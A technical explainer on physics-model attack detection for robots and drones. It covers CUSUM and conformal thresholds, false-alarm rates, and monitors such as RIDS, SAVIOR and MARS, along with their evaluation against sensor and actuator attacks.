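The table shows how the sum changes for b = 0.5 and τ = 3, starting from S = 0. The last column shows the resetting four-sample window from the earlier example.

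| Sample | S with residuals of 1.5 | S with residuals of 1.0 | S with residuals of 0.5 | Window total with residuals of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0, alarm | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0, then reset |
| 5 | | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | | 3.5, alarm | 0 | 3.0 |

Residuals of 1.5 add 1.0 to the sum per sample, so it reaches the threshold at the third sample and exceeds it at the fourth, which triggers the alarm. Residuals of 0.5 never trigger an alarm, because the allowance cancels them exactly. The window missed residuals of 1.0, but CUSUM catches them at the seventh sample.

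An isolated spike raises the sum only temporarily. A residual of 2.5 raises it to 2.0, and normal residuals of 0.3 then bring it back to zero over the next ten samples.

The allowance has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, or the sum will climb to the threshold even without an attack. For Gaussian noise that average is about 0.8σ, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a sensor whose residuals have a standard deviation below about 0.63. Murguia and Ruths use the chi-squared score z in CUSUM instead of |r| and prove that the allowance must then exceed m, the number of readings. An allowance just above this limit makes the monitor most sensitive to attacks, but also to small errors in the noise model, while a much larger allowance hides attacks.

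Choosing τ is harder because no exact formula links it to the false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths divide the range of S below the threshold into many small levels and calculate the probability of moving from each level to every other. A toy version with two levels shows the idea. Suppose that from the low level S stays low with probability 0.99 and moves to the high level with probability 0.01. From the high level it returns to low with probability 0.9 and crosses the threshold with probability 0.1. If A and B are the average numbers of samples until an alarm from the low and high levels, then

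A = 1 + 0.99A + 0.01B

B = 1 + 0.9A

which gives A = 1,010. A false alarm occurs on average every 1,010 samples, and the engineer adjusts τ and repeats the calculation until the interval is acceptable.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists further rules. One keeps separate sums for positive and negative residuals, another gives recent residuals more weight, and a third compares the distribution of recent residuals with the distribution during normal operation.

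### From samples to hours of operation

A false-alarm probability per sample can look negligible and still make a monitor unusable, because a robot takes so many samples. The mean time between false alarms is the time between samples divided by the false-alarm probability per sample:

| False-alarm probability per sample | One sample every 1 ms | One sample every 3 ms | One sample every 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
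| 5% | 0.02 s | 0.06 s | 2 s |
| 1% | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 10 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 s | 3 s | 100 s |
| 1 in a million | 17 min | 50 min | 28 h |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 347 days | 32 years |

The conventional 5% significance level suits a single experiment better than a continuous monitor. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses it for a simulated drone that samples its sensors every 0.1 seconds, with a threshold of 7.81 for the three lidar readings and 12.59 for the six satellite navigation readings. If the monitor tests every sample, each of the two tests raises a false alarm every 2 seconds on average.

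Gualandi and Papadopoulos chose a false-alarm probability of one in a million per sample and took this to mean one false alarm every 0.95 years. But at one sample every 3 ms, a million samples last only 50 minutes. Averaging about a year between false alarms requires a probability of one in ten billion. This would raise their threshold only from 779 to about 847, so in theory, making false alarms far rarer would reduce sensitivity only slightly.

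Alarms also tend to come in bursts when windows overlap. Consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 samples, so a total that crosses the threshold often stays above it for several samples. An operator would see each burst as one incident, so incidents are further apart than the table suggests.

Long intervals between false alarms are also hard to verify. Urbina and colleagues estimate the mean interval by running the system without attacks and dividing the running time by the number of alarms. An eight-hour recording with no alarms shows, with 95% confidence, only that the mean interval is longer than about 2.7 hours. Engineers have to rely on the noise model for intervals approaching a year.

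### When the noise model is wrong

That trust is often misplaced. If the noise in Gualandi and Papadopoulos's readings and model had a standard deviation 5% larger than assumed, normal operation would exceed their threshold about once every 600 samples (about every 2 seconds at their sampling rate) instead of once every million.

The formulas assume that the model's only error is random noise of known size, independent from one sample to the next. Real robots break this assumption. Wind pushes a drone in the same direction for seconds at a time, and it caused false alarms in a simulation by Quinonez and colleagues. An arm accelerates less for the same torque while it holds a heavy part. Wear changes the friction in a joint over months. Contact with a table or a person adds forces that the equations do not contain. A switch between modes, such as from take-off to hovering, can make a model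 that fitted well suddenly fit badly.

A stateful test adds up residuals over time, which suppresses independent noise. But these model errors persist, so the test amplifies them as readily as a lasting attack.

The shape of the noise distribution may matter less than whether the noise is correlated between sensors. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) tested this on a simulated power grid. With three kinds of independent, non-Gaussian noise, the detector's F1 score stayed between 0.954 and 0.979. When the noise was correlated between sensors but the detector treated it as independent, the score fell to about 0.64.

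Engineers can remedy some of these problems by measuring the wind, giving the model the load's weight, or using a different threshold in each mode. CUSUM needs particular care because both its settings depend on the noise. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated a plant and found that CUSUM needed a new allowance for each noise level, while a competing method needed only a new threshold.

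A threshold can also adapt to recent residuals. This helps with slow wear, but an attacker who increases the residuals slowly enough could raise the threshold along with them.

### Thresholds from recorded runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from recordings of normal operation, without assuming how the noise is distributed. Roboticists have recently adopted it to detect failures, such as a dropped object, and it also works for residuals.

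An engineer records n normal runs that were not used to build the model and notes the highest score in each. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α per run, the engineer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, that is the 95th score, or the fifth highest. If the next normal run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, the chance of any false alarm during it is at most 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for a whole run, which is easier for an operator to interpret than a rate per sample.

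*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that using each run's highest score makes the threshold conservative. The most turbulent moment sets the threshold for the whole task, so an attack during a calm phase can raise the score considerably without triggering an alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) therefore varies the threshold during the task. It takes the average score of normal runs at each moment and adds a margin based on how far individual runs strayed from that average. The paper treats its false-alarm rate as approximate because it omits a correction for the limited number of runs.

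The guarantee depends on future runs resembling the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds this way for a two-armed robot and warns that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot weaken the guarantee. Small samples can also make thresholds unreliable. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), a threshold based on 70 normal observations flagged most observations made under changed conditions, and the researchers had to relax it.

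A low false-alarm rate also requires recordings of many normal runs. Limiting the rate to 1% per run takes at least 99 of them, and limiting it to 0.1% takes at least 999.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not how many attacks the monitor misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that uses examples of unsafe behaviour to limit the miss rate instead. That makes sense for accidents, which tend to repeat, but an attacker can choose behaviour that resembles none of the examples.

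### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an attack occurs in one of every 10,000 runs, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 12% of normal runs. These rates are close to those of the screen built by Alemzadeh and colleagues, although that screen's false alarms came from simulated runs with harmless tampering.

In 10,000 runs that include one attack, the monitor raises about 1,200 false alarms. Because it misses one attack in ten, it raises about 1,330 false alarms for every attack it detects. More than 99.9% of its alarms are therefore false.

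This is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% barely changes the odds that an alarm is true. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.009% per run, or one false alarm in 11,000 normal runs. A conformal threshold could guarantee this only after about 11,000 recorded normal runs. With ten-minute runs sampled every 3 ms, the equivalent false-alarm rate is about one in two billion samples.

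A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it confirms 90% of true alarms and only 1% of false ones, the 1,200 false alarms fall to 12. But two monitors that use the same sensors and model will often be wrong at the same time.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. An extra line in a log is nearly harmless, but an emergency stop during surgery can itself harm the patient. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a less direct consequence, alert fatigue, in which people stop trusting a system that keeps raising false alarms. Operators may then dismiss a real alarm.

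### Measuring how well a monitor works

Researchers usually compare detectors with an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. They run the same attacks at many thresholds and plot the share of attacks detected against the false-alarm rate. A good detector catches most attacks with few false alarms, so its curve rises steeply at the left edge.

These plots can make a robot's attack detector look better than it is. If the horizontal axis shows false alarms per sample, a point at 1% looks excellent, but a detector that checks a sample every 3 ms would then raise a false alarm every 0.3 seconds on average. The useful part of the curve is so close to the left edge that it is usually invisible.

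ROC curves also don't show time to detection, the delay between the start of an attack and the alarm. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 61 cm during a delay of 0.61 seconds, which may be harmless in a field but disastrous beside a person. With residuals of 1.5, raising τ from 3 to 6 in the CUSUM example delays the alarm from the fourth sample to the seventh. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the mean time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, so accepting a somewhat longer delay can make false alarms much rarer. The fastest test isn't always the most accurate. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports better accuracy than a version of CUSUM designed for the quickest detection.

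A more serious problem is that an ROC curve keeps the attacks fixed while the threshold changes. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the attack just below it, making the attack smaller if the engineer lowers the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero at every threshold, so a good detector and a useless one get the same ROC curve.

Detectors differ in how much damage an attacker can do while staying hidden. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the worst damage an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the mean time between false alarms. For each threshold, they count the false alarms in a recording without attacks and calculate the attack that does the most damage while keeping the score below that threshold. A lower curve means that a hidden attacker can do less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

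They applied the measure to a water tank, where an attacker falsifies the level reading to make the tank overflow. The tank overflows once the true level is 0.3 m above the reported one. With the stateless test, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The recording without attacks lasted eight hours, so that average is based on only about three false alarms.

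Urbina and colleagues recommend using data from real operation to estimate false alarms and simulation to find the worst attack, since testing such attacks on real equipment could damage it. Simulations predict false alarms poorly because they leave out much of what disturbs a real machine.

The measure can compare models as well as decision rules. In the same plant, a hidden attacker could make the water dangerously acidic in under three minutes when the monitor used a linear model or a simpler nonlinear one. With the most detailed nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes.

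## Learning the invariants of drones and ground vehicles

A monitor's threshold has to allow for its model's errors, so the accuracy of the equations limits how well it can detect attacks. Alemzadeh and colleagues had the RAVEN II's design files and tuned the remaining coefficients by hand. The owner of a commercial drone usually has no design files and often can't read its controller's source code. With system identification, the owner can instead record the vehicle's commands and motion over several trips, and a program finds the coefficients that make the equations fit the recordings.

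The first of these monitors for mobile robots still used hand-written equations. Its designers concentrated instead on deciding what to believe when the sensors disagree.

### Which sensor to believe

The simplest approach is to take a majority vote among the sensors, but an attacker who falsifies two of three sensors in the same way controls the result and makes the accurate sensor look faulty. Voting also fails to detect an attack on the motors, because all three sensors give matching, accurate readings of a motion that no one commanded.

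*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* presents a system called RIDS (robot intrusion detection system) that brings in the dynamics model as a further witness. RIDS runs several estimators side by side, each of which assumes that a different set of sensors is clean. In every control cycle, each estimator goes through four steps:

1. It predicts the robot's new state from the old state and the planned command, and compares the prediction with the sensors it trusts. It attributes any difference to the motors, and calculates how far the real wheel speeds must have strayed from the commanded ones.
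2. It repeats the prediction with the corrected wheel speeds.
3. It adjusts the result towards the trusted readings, as a Kalman filter does.
4. It compares the adjusted state with the remaining sensors. The differences are its estimates of how much an attacker has falsified each one.

An estimator that relies on a false sensor usually produces a contradiction. Suppose the positioning system reports that a two-wheeled robot has jumped 7 cm to the side. No combination of wheel speeds can move such a robot sideways, so the estimator that relies on the positioning system receives a low likelihood. RIDS selects the estimator with the highest likelihood and applies chi-squared tests to that estimator's estimates of the falsifications. *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018) gives the full derivation.

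Three sensors have seven possible combinations of clean and corrupted in which at least one is clean, and each additional sensor roughly doubles that number. To save computing time, RIDS can run only one estimator per sensor, each relying on that sensor alone. This detects the same attacks but measures them less precisely.

The test robot was a Khepera III, a small two-wheeled laboratory robot, which crossed a room of 3 by 4 metres at about 5 cm/s. It had wheel encoders, a laser scanner (lidar) and a motion-capture system that tracked its position. The researchers made 20 runs and attacked the robot in 11 of them. These are some of the attacks:

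| Attack | What changed | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wheel commands | Left wheel slowed and right wheel sped up by about 4 cm/s | 0.49 s |
| Jammed wheel | Left wheel stopped | 0.76 s |
| False position | Reported position shifted by 7 cm | 0.30 s |
| Disconnected lidar | All distances read as zero | 0.23 s |
| False wheel count and false position | 100 extra encoder steps, then a 10 cm shift | 0.33 s and 0.31 s |

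RIDS detected all 11 attacks and identified their targets, even when only one of the three sensors was clean. The average delay was 0.40 seconds, in which the robot travels 2 cm. On average, 0.86% of time instants were false positives and 0.97% were false negatives.

Both rates are per control cycle, so they are less impressive than they look. A sensor alarm required two failed tests in a row and took 0.35 seconds on average, which suggests a cycle of a little under 0.2 seconds. At that pace, a false-positive rate of 0.86% means one false positive about every 20 seconds. But the researchers also counted an alarm as false if it named the wrong sensor, and most of the errors occurred just as an attack started or stopped, so false alarms were probably rarer during undisturbed driving.

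The precision of RIDS's estimates also depends on which sensor remains uncorrupted. When RIDS relied on lidar alone, its estimates of wheel tampering had about ten times the variance they had with motion capture alone. In these experiments, position shifts below 2 cm and speed changes below 0.6 cm/s escaped detection, but few robots outside a laboratory can measure their position to the centimetre.

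RIDS also needs someone to supply the equations of motion and the noise levels. It trusts the planner, the program that computes the commands, so, like the cart model, it can't detect a change to the control gains. *RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), a later version from the same group, aims to detect misbehaviour of any origin, including hardware failures as well as attacks.

### One model for the vehicle and its controller

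Choi and colleagues removed both limitations by fitting one linear model to the vehicle and its controller together. The model has the same form as in the cart example, x' = Ax + Bu, but u is now the target, such as a roll angle.

They begin with a template, a set of equations whose form is known and whose numbers are not. Every quadcopter obeys the same equations of motion. For roll, the template is

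angular acceleration = lk(ω₄² − ω₂²) / I

where ω₂ and ω₄ are the speeds of the two rotors on opposite sides, l is the distance from a rotor to the centre of mass, k is a constant that relates rotor speed to thrust, and I is the drone's resistance to being rolled. The second half of the template is a PID controller. Real autopilots use more elaborate controllers, but Choi and colleagues argue that a PID controller comes close enough, since the errors it introduces are much smaller than those an attack causes.

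The state of the body and controller together consists of three numbers. Two are the body's current roll angle and how fast that angle is changing, since its future roll depends on both. The third is the controller's running sum of past errors. The matrix A therefore has three rows and three columns.

Next, the vehicle has to fly. A program generates random but sensible missions by stringing together operations such as taking off, flying to a waypoint, hovering and landing, with random distances and heights. Choi and colleagues recorded 20 missions per vehicle, though for the IRIS+, a commercial quadcopter, the model's error stopped falling after about five. A standard MATLAB tool then found the best-fitting numbers in less than a minute. Written out row by row, the result for the roll angle of the IRIS+ with the ArduCopter autopilot was:

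x₁' = 0.9884x₁ − 0.0493x₂ − 0.0242x₃ + 0.0025u

x₂' = 0.0025x₁ + 0.9999x₂

x₃' = 0.0025x₂ + x₃

predicted roll = 1.8651x₁ + 16.8655x₂ + 10.0631x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three numbers that make up the state, and u is the target roll in degrees. The recurring 0.0025 is the time step in seconds, so the monitor makes 400 predictions a second. If the drone is level and its target changes to a roll of 10 degrees, the state after one step is (0.025, 0, 0), and the predicted roll is 1.8651 × 0.025, or about 0.05 degrees. Repeating the calculation gives about 2 degrees after 0.1 seconds, 6 degrees after 0.25 seconds and 10 degrees after 0.5 seconds. The prediction then overshoots to 11 degrees before it settles.

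Choi and colleagues also have to insert the monitor into the autopilot, which may be available only as machine code. They find the main control loop by counting function calls. In one recording, a function that ran once called another 87,658 times, and that second function was the loop. To find where the program stores the roll angle, they look for the memory location whose values over a mission most closely follow the model's. They then add the check to the program and insert a jump to it in the loop.

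### What a threshold of 91 degrees means

The model responds a little later than the real vehicle in some manoeuvres. Choi and colleagues line up the two recordings using a technique borrowed from speech recognition, and set the length of the monitoring window to the longest lag, which is 2.6 seconds for the IRIS+. The threshold is the largest error that accumulated in any window of normal flight, reported as "91 degree".

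This can't be an ordinary angle, since a drone with a roll error of 91 degrees would be flying on its side. It can't be a plain sum of errors either. A full window contains 1,040 samples, so the drone would exceed that sum with an average error of 0.09 degrees. The algorithm in the paper squares each residual, adds up the squares and divides by the number of samples so far in the window:

score = (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₜ²) / t

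The 91 is therefore an average squared error, and its square root is about 9.5 degrees. A simplified version of the code elsewhere in the paper leaves out both the squaring and the division. When Quinonez and colleagues rebuilt the method, they also averaged the squared errors.

On this reading, the IRIS+ monitor is tolerant enough that the drone could fail to respond at all to a 5-degree roll command without triggering an alarm.

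The formula also shows why detection can take much less time than the full 2.6-second window. If the residual is close to zero for the first second of a window and then jumps to 30 degrees, the score passes 91 after another 0.11 seconds, because each sample adds 900 to the sum. With a jump to 15 degrees, this takes 0.68 seconds. If the 15-degree jump comes two seconds into the window, the score would need another 1.4 seconds to reach the threshold, but the window ends first. The sum then returns to zero and the model restarts from the current readings, which removes part of the evidence. A steady residual of 9 degrees never triggers an alarm.

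The other vehicles have different settings. A 3DR Solo quadcopter has a window of 0.5 seconds and a threshold of 13.5 (3.7 degrees), while a home-built quadcopter has a window of 4.7 seconds and a threshold of 20.7 (4.5 degrees).

### Tests on eleven vehicles

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 11 vehicles, counting the IRIS+ twice because it flew with two autopilots. The vehicles were quadcopters, rovers and one six-rotor drone, and more than half existed only in simulation. The check slowed the control program by less than 2.3% on every vehicle.

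Each vehicle completed 20 new missions without an attack, and none of the monitors raised a false alarm. With only 20 missions per vehicle, however, the false-alarm rate for a single vehicle could still be as high as 14% per mission, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 220 missions lowers this limit to 1.4%, provided the vehicles are similar enough to pool.

In another 20 missions per vehicle, the researchers simulated attacks on sensor readings, motor signals and stored control parameters by adding code to the autopilot. The monitors detected every attack, after an average of 0.2 seconds. Individual trials with two real vehicles show how the delay depends on the type of attack:

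| Vehicle | Attack | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ quadcopter | False inertial readings | 0.1 s |
| IRIS+ quadcopter | One motor signal held constant | 0.1 s |
| IRIS+ quadcopter | Control gain changed by a factor of six | 1.1 s |
| Erle-Rover | Altered steering signal | 0.1 s |
| Erle-Rover | False GPS position | 0.6 s |

The changed gain took longest to detect because its effect has to build up in the drone's motion. The first two attacks crashed the drone despite the prompt alarm because the monitor could not take over. Members of the same group later used the fitted models in place of attacked sensors (Choi, Kate and colleagues, *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*).

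The attacks were large, which makes the perfect detection rate less surprising. In a test of different strengths, the weakest random attack replaced the roll angle with values of up to 36 degrees in either direction. That alone produces an average squared error of about 430, nearly five times the threshold. The monitors began to miss attacks only when the researchers raised the threshold far above the value they had chosen. The results show that the method catches crude attacks quickly, but they are little evidence that it catches careful ones, and later researchers found ways to evade it.

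Because the model is fitted to the controller and the vehicle together, new firmware or retuned gains may require a new fit. For example, a model fitted to the IRIS+ with the PX4 autopilot predicted the same aircraft's behavior poorly when it ran ArduCopter. Extra cargo also changes the model, and Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each load.

### Why a drone needs nonlinear equations

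In a linear model, doubling the command doubles the response, and reversing the command reverses it. That is a fair description of how a drone's roll angle follows its target, but not of how the drone moves through the air. Quinonez and colleagues therefore built their monitor, SAVIOR, on the nonlinear equations of flight. The one for vertical motion is

vertical acceleration = (T/m) cos φ cos θ − g

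where T is the total thrust of the rotors, m the drone's mass, φ its roll, θ its pitch (how far it leans forwards or backwards) and g the acceleration due to gravity. A level drone hovers when T = mg. If it then leans to one side at the same thrust, part of the thrust pushes it sideways and it sinks:

| Roll angle | Downward acceleration | Height lost in one second, ignoring drag |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.04 m/s² | 2 cm |
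| 15° | 0.33 m/s² | 17 cm |
| 30° | 1.31 m/s² | 66 cm |
| 45° | 2.87 m/s² | 1.4 m |

A linear model fitted around level hover predicts no loss of height, however far the drone tilts. No other linear model does much better, because the drone sinks whether it leans left or right. The monitor's alarm threshold must be high enough to allow for this error in sharp turns, which lets an attacker cause large deviations in gentle flight without being detected.

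The full model has 12 equations, for position, speed, angles and rates of rotation. They contain seven numbers that differ from drone to drone: the mass, three moments of inertia (resistance to rotation about each axis), the distance from the centre to a rotor, and two factors for thrust and drag. Quinonez and colleagues recorded several missions and used a least-squares fit, which searches for the values that minimise

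the sum over all samples of (predicted reading − actual reading)²

They need to do this only once per drone. Every number in the flight equations has a physical meaning. They could have trained a neural network on the same recordings, but argue that it may learn motions no real drone can make and that its alarms would be hard to explain.

Ground vehicles have their own standard equations. Quinonez and colleagues use the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel:

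β = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_r + l_f))

turn rate = (v / l_r) sin β

Here δ is the steering angle, v is the speed, β is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of motion, and l_r and l_f are the distances from the centre of mass to the rear and front axles. For a model car with l_r and l_f both 15 cm, driving at 1 m/s with a steering angle of 20 degrees, β is 10.3 degrees and the car should turn by about 68 degrees per second. If the measured turn rate is different, something is wrong with the steering, the speed or the sensors.

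An ordinary Kalman filter can't use such equations directly because it assumes fixed matrices. The extended version calculates new matrices at every step from the slopes of the equations at the current state, so it can account for effects that change with the drone's angle. One more degree of roll barely reduces a drone's lift in level flight, but at 30 degrees it increases the downward acceleration by about 0.09 m/s². SAVIOR then applies a separate CUSUM test to each sensor's residuals, which avoids the gaps in detection caused by a window that resets.

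### How much better SAVIOR performed

Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on an Intel Aero drone with the PX4 autopilot, a simulated drone, and a model car that uses its camera to follow a line. SAVIOR took 0.2 seconds to detect a false GPS signal. On the car, it took 0.1 seconds to detect an attack that shifted the line's apparent position by half a metre.

They also compared SAVIOR with their own version of Choi and colleagues' method. Both monitors watched a drone while an attack shifted its gyroscope readings by varying amounts. SAVIOR detected nearly all the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the older method did so only with a false-alarm rate of about 40%. SAVIOR was also faster, and the comparison on the car had a similar outcome. The false-alarm rates are presumably per sample, in which case even 2% is far too high for everyday flying.

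In another test, the attacker knew each monitor's threshold and falsified the altitude reading for 20 seconds, always by the largest amount that would stay within it. Neither monitor raised an alarm. The drone crashed with the older method. SAVIOR's tighter threshold limited the attacker to smaller changes, so the drone drifted only slightly from its height and returned when the attack ended.

The comparison doesn't show where the improvement came from, since SAVIOR has both a better model and a better decision rule. Quinonez and colleagues credit both. They say that linear predictions are less accurate and so need a higher threshold, and that a resetting window delays the detection of weak attacks. To separate the two effects, they would also have had to test a linear model with CUSUM and a nonlinear model with a window. Some evidence suggests that each matters. On a simulated flight between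 three waypoints, the linear filter made visibly larger errors than the nonlinear one whenever the target changed. In the water plant that Urbina and colleagues studied, using a more detailed model and accumulating residuals over time each limited hidden attacks. How much each contributes on a drone remains unknown.

The older method may also have been at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues fitted the window to each vehicle and ran the model without sensor readings until the window ended. The rebuilt version used a fixed 3-second window and a linear Kalman filter, which corrects its predictions with the readings. The 40% is therefore the result for a linear monitor with a resetting window, and the original might have done better or worse.

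SAVIOR needs slightly more computing power than the older method. It took up 5.4% of the processor time on the Intel Aero, whose flight controller runs at only 180 MHz, compared with 14% for the autopilot's own state estimator. On the car, SAVIOR used about 2.3%.

### Gusts of wind

SAVIOR's greater precision can cause false alarms in windy weather. In a simulation, strong gusts set off alarms because the drone's rate of roll no longer matched SAVIOR's predictions. Quinonez and colleagues had flown the real drone in calm air, so they had no outdoor data on the problem.

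The older method seems to have handled wind better. Choi and colleagues report that a quadcopter making a sharp turn produced only small errors at wind speeds of up to 25 m/s (storm force), and large ones at 30 m/s. They presumably simulated these conditions. Their loose threshold may be part of the reason, but the choice of model probably matters too. Their model predicts how the roll angle follows its target. In wind, the navigation software sets a new target so that the drone leans into the wind, the controller holds that angle, and the prediction remains correct. SAVIOR's model predicts motion from the rotor commands. A drone compensating for wind sends unusual commands and moves less than they would normally make it move, which looks like an attack on the motors.

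Tolerating wind means missing some attacks. If a false GPS position leads the navigation software to choose the wrong roll angle, the drone will follow that angle correctly, and a model of roll alone will not detect the attack.

Quinonez and colleagues propose fitting the drone with a small ultrasonic wind sensor and adding wind force to the equations. This stopped the false alarms in their simulation, but they have not yet tried it on a real drone. The sensor also adds weight and cost, and an attacker might falsify its readings too.

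### Drone monitors since 2025

Newer monitors for PX4 drones keep the nonlinear equations and add better information about the forces on the drone. *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks on the inertial sensors (the gyroscope and accelerometer), which can crash a drone within seconds. A spare set of the same type helps little, because the sound or radio interference that disturbs one set also disturbs the other. GPS can't replace the inertial sensors either, because it typically delivers only 5 to 10 readings a second, compared with their 100 or so, which is too slow to keep a drone balanced.

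MARS adds a tachometer to each rotor. This cheap sensor counts revolutions optically or magnetically, and according to Meng and colleagues, neither sound nor radio interference can disturb it. In hover, a propeller's thrust is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, so a rotor that spins 5% faster pushes about 10% harder. MARS calculates the total thrust and the turning forces from the four rotor speeds, the drone's velocity and its compass heading. An extended Kalman filter converts these into an estimate of the drone's angles without using the inertial sensors. The monitor compares this estimate with the inertial readings and applies a CUSUM test within a sliding window.

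The main advance over SAVIOR is that the two estimates are independent, whereas SAVIOR's filter corrects itself with the same gyroscope readings that an attacker may have falsified. Measured rotor speeds are also better evidence than commands, since a motor may not follow the controller's commands.

Meng and colleagues tested MARS in large-scale simulations and on real drones, which completed their missions despite the attacks. MARS detected attacks faster and more accurately than earlier monitors. Its calculation is most accurate near hover and becomes less accurate as the drone flies faster or turns more sharply. MARS also depends on untampered position and heading readings, so an attacker who falsified the GPS signal at the same time would undermine it.

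*VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead refines the equations. Its flight model includes detailed aerodynamic forces and the forces and torques of the propellers, which the simpler equations in SAVIOR leave out or reduce to a constant. The aim is to make the normal residuals so small that a careful attacker can do little without being detected. A short buffer of data also protects the state estimate from the first moments of a fast attack on the inertial sensors. In tests on the PX4 autopilot, the system detected several realistic attacks, including some designed to evade detection, and reduced their effects.

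Even with better equations, sensor error limits how small an attack a defence can detect. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences ignore false GPS shifts of up to 10 metres because shifts that small look like ordinary GPS error. RIDS could detect a shift of 2 cm, but it used motion-capture cameras. A 10-metre error is usually harmless to a drone flying alone in open air, but it can be dangerous in a swarm, where each drone steers by the reported positions of its neighbours.

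Detection depends on how fast a false offset grows as well as on its size. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out that residual-based monitors react well to a sudden offset but can fail to raise an alarm for a long time if the offset grows slowly. Some attacks start by changing the sensor's configuration and leave its readings alone at first. *ConfuSense* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2025) found that neither current drone software nor existing countermeasures could handle these attacks.

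## Checking industrial arms against expected torque, path and appearance

A factory arm is easier to predict than a drone. It has a fixed base and faces no wind, its maker knows the mass of every part, and it often repeats one task for months. But an attacker can do harm with much smaller movements. An arm that places a component two millimetres too low may produce faulty products for weeks before anyone notices. The robot's own records may not reveal the attack. *ViSTR-GP* recounts that in 2017 Quarta and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter the path of an ABB IRB 140, a common industrial arm, and also manipulate its interface and logs so that operators believed it was working normally.

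### The torque a movement should need

The arm's equation of motion is the one that the RAVEN II screen used, written more compactly:

B(q)q̈ + ν(q, q̇) = τ

Here q, q̇ and q̈ are the joints' angles, speeds and accelerations, and τ is the torque from the motors. The diagonal entries of the inertia matrix B(q) give the torque each joint needs per unit of its own acceleration, and the other entries give the torque it needs per unit of another joint's acceleration. The term ν combines gravity, friction and the torques that moving joints exert on one another.

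The RAVEN II screen calculated the acceleration from a known torque. A torque check uses the same equation in reverse. It calculates the torque that the measured motion should have needed and compares it with the torque the motors delivered. This works even on an arm without torque sensors, because an electric motor's torque is proportional to its current.

Suppose a single joint lifts a uniform link that is 1 m long and weighs 6 kg. The link is horizontal and accelerates upwards at 1.5 rad/s², overcoming friction takes 3 N·m, and the motor and gearbox produce 10 N·m per ampere. Someone has attached a 1 kg weight to the tip, but the model does not include this weight.

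| | Expected | With the extra 1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 N·m | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 N·m |
| Gravity | 29.4 N·m | 39.2 N·m |
| Friction | 3.0 N·m | 3.0 N·m |
| Total torque | 35.4 N·m | 46.7 N·m |
| Motor current | 3.54 A | 4.67 A |

The residual is 11.3 N·m, about a third of the expected torque. If the link hung straight down, gravity would exert no torque on the joint, and the same weight at the same acceleration would add only 1.5 N·m. A torque check is therefore much more sensitive in some poses than in others.

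The attacks a monitor can detect also depend on which torque signal it uses. If an attacker alters a command and the motor carries it out, the measured current fits the motion, so only a monitor that uses the commanded torque will find a residual. Neither signal reveals a change to the robot's program, because the torque still matches the arm's movement even though the movement is wrong.

### Momentum instead of acceleration

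This check is difficult because it requires acceleration, which is hard to estimate accurately. Encoders measure angles, so the software calculates speed from the difference between two readings and acceleration from the difference between two speeds, and each step magnifies the errors. If readings arrive every millisecond and each can be off by 0.00001 rad, the speed can be wrong by 0.02 rad/s and the acceleration by 40 rad/s². For the link in the example, that is a torque error of 80 N·m, seven times the residual from the extra weight. Smoothing the readings reduces the error but delays the alarm. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) names both the noise and the delay as weaknesses of methods that estimate acceleration.

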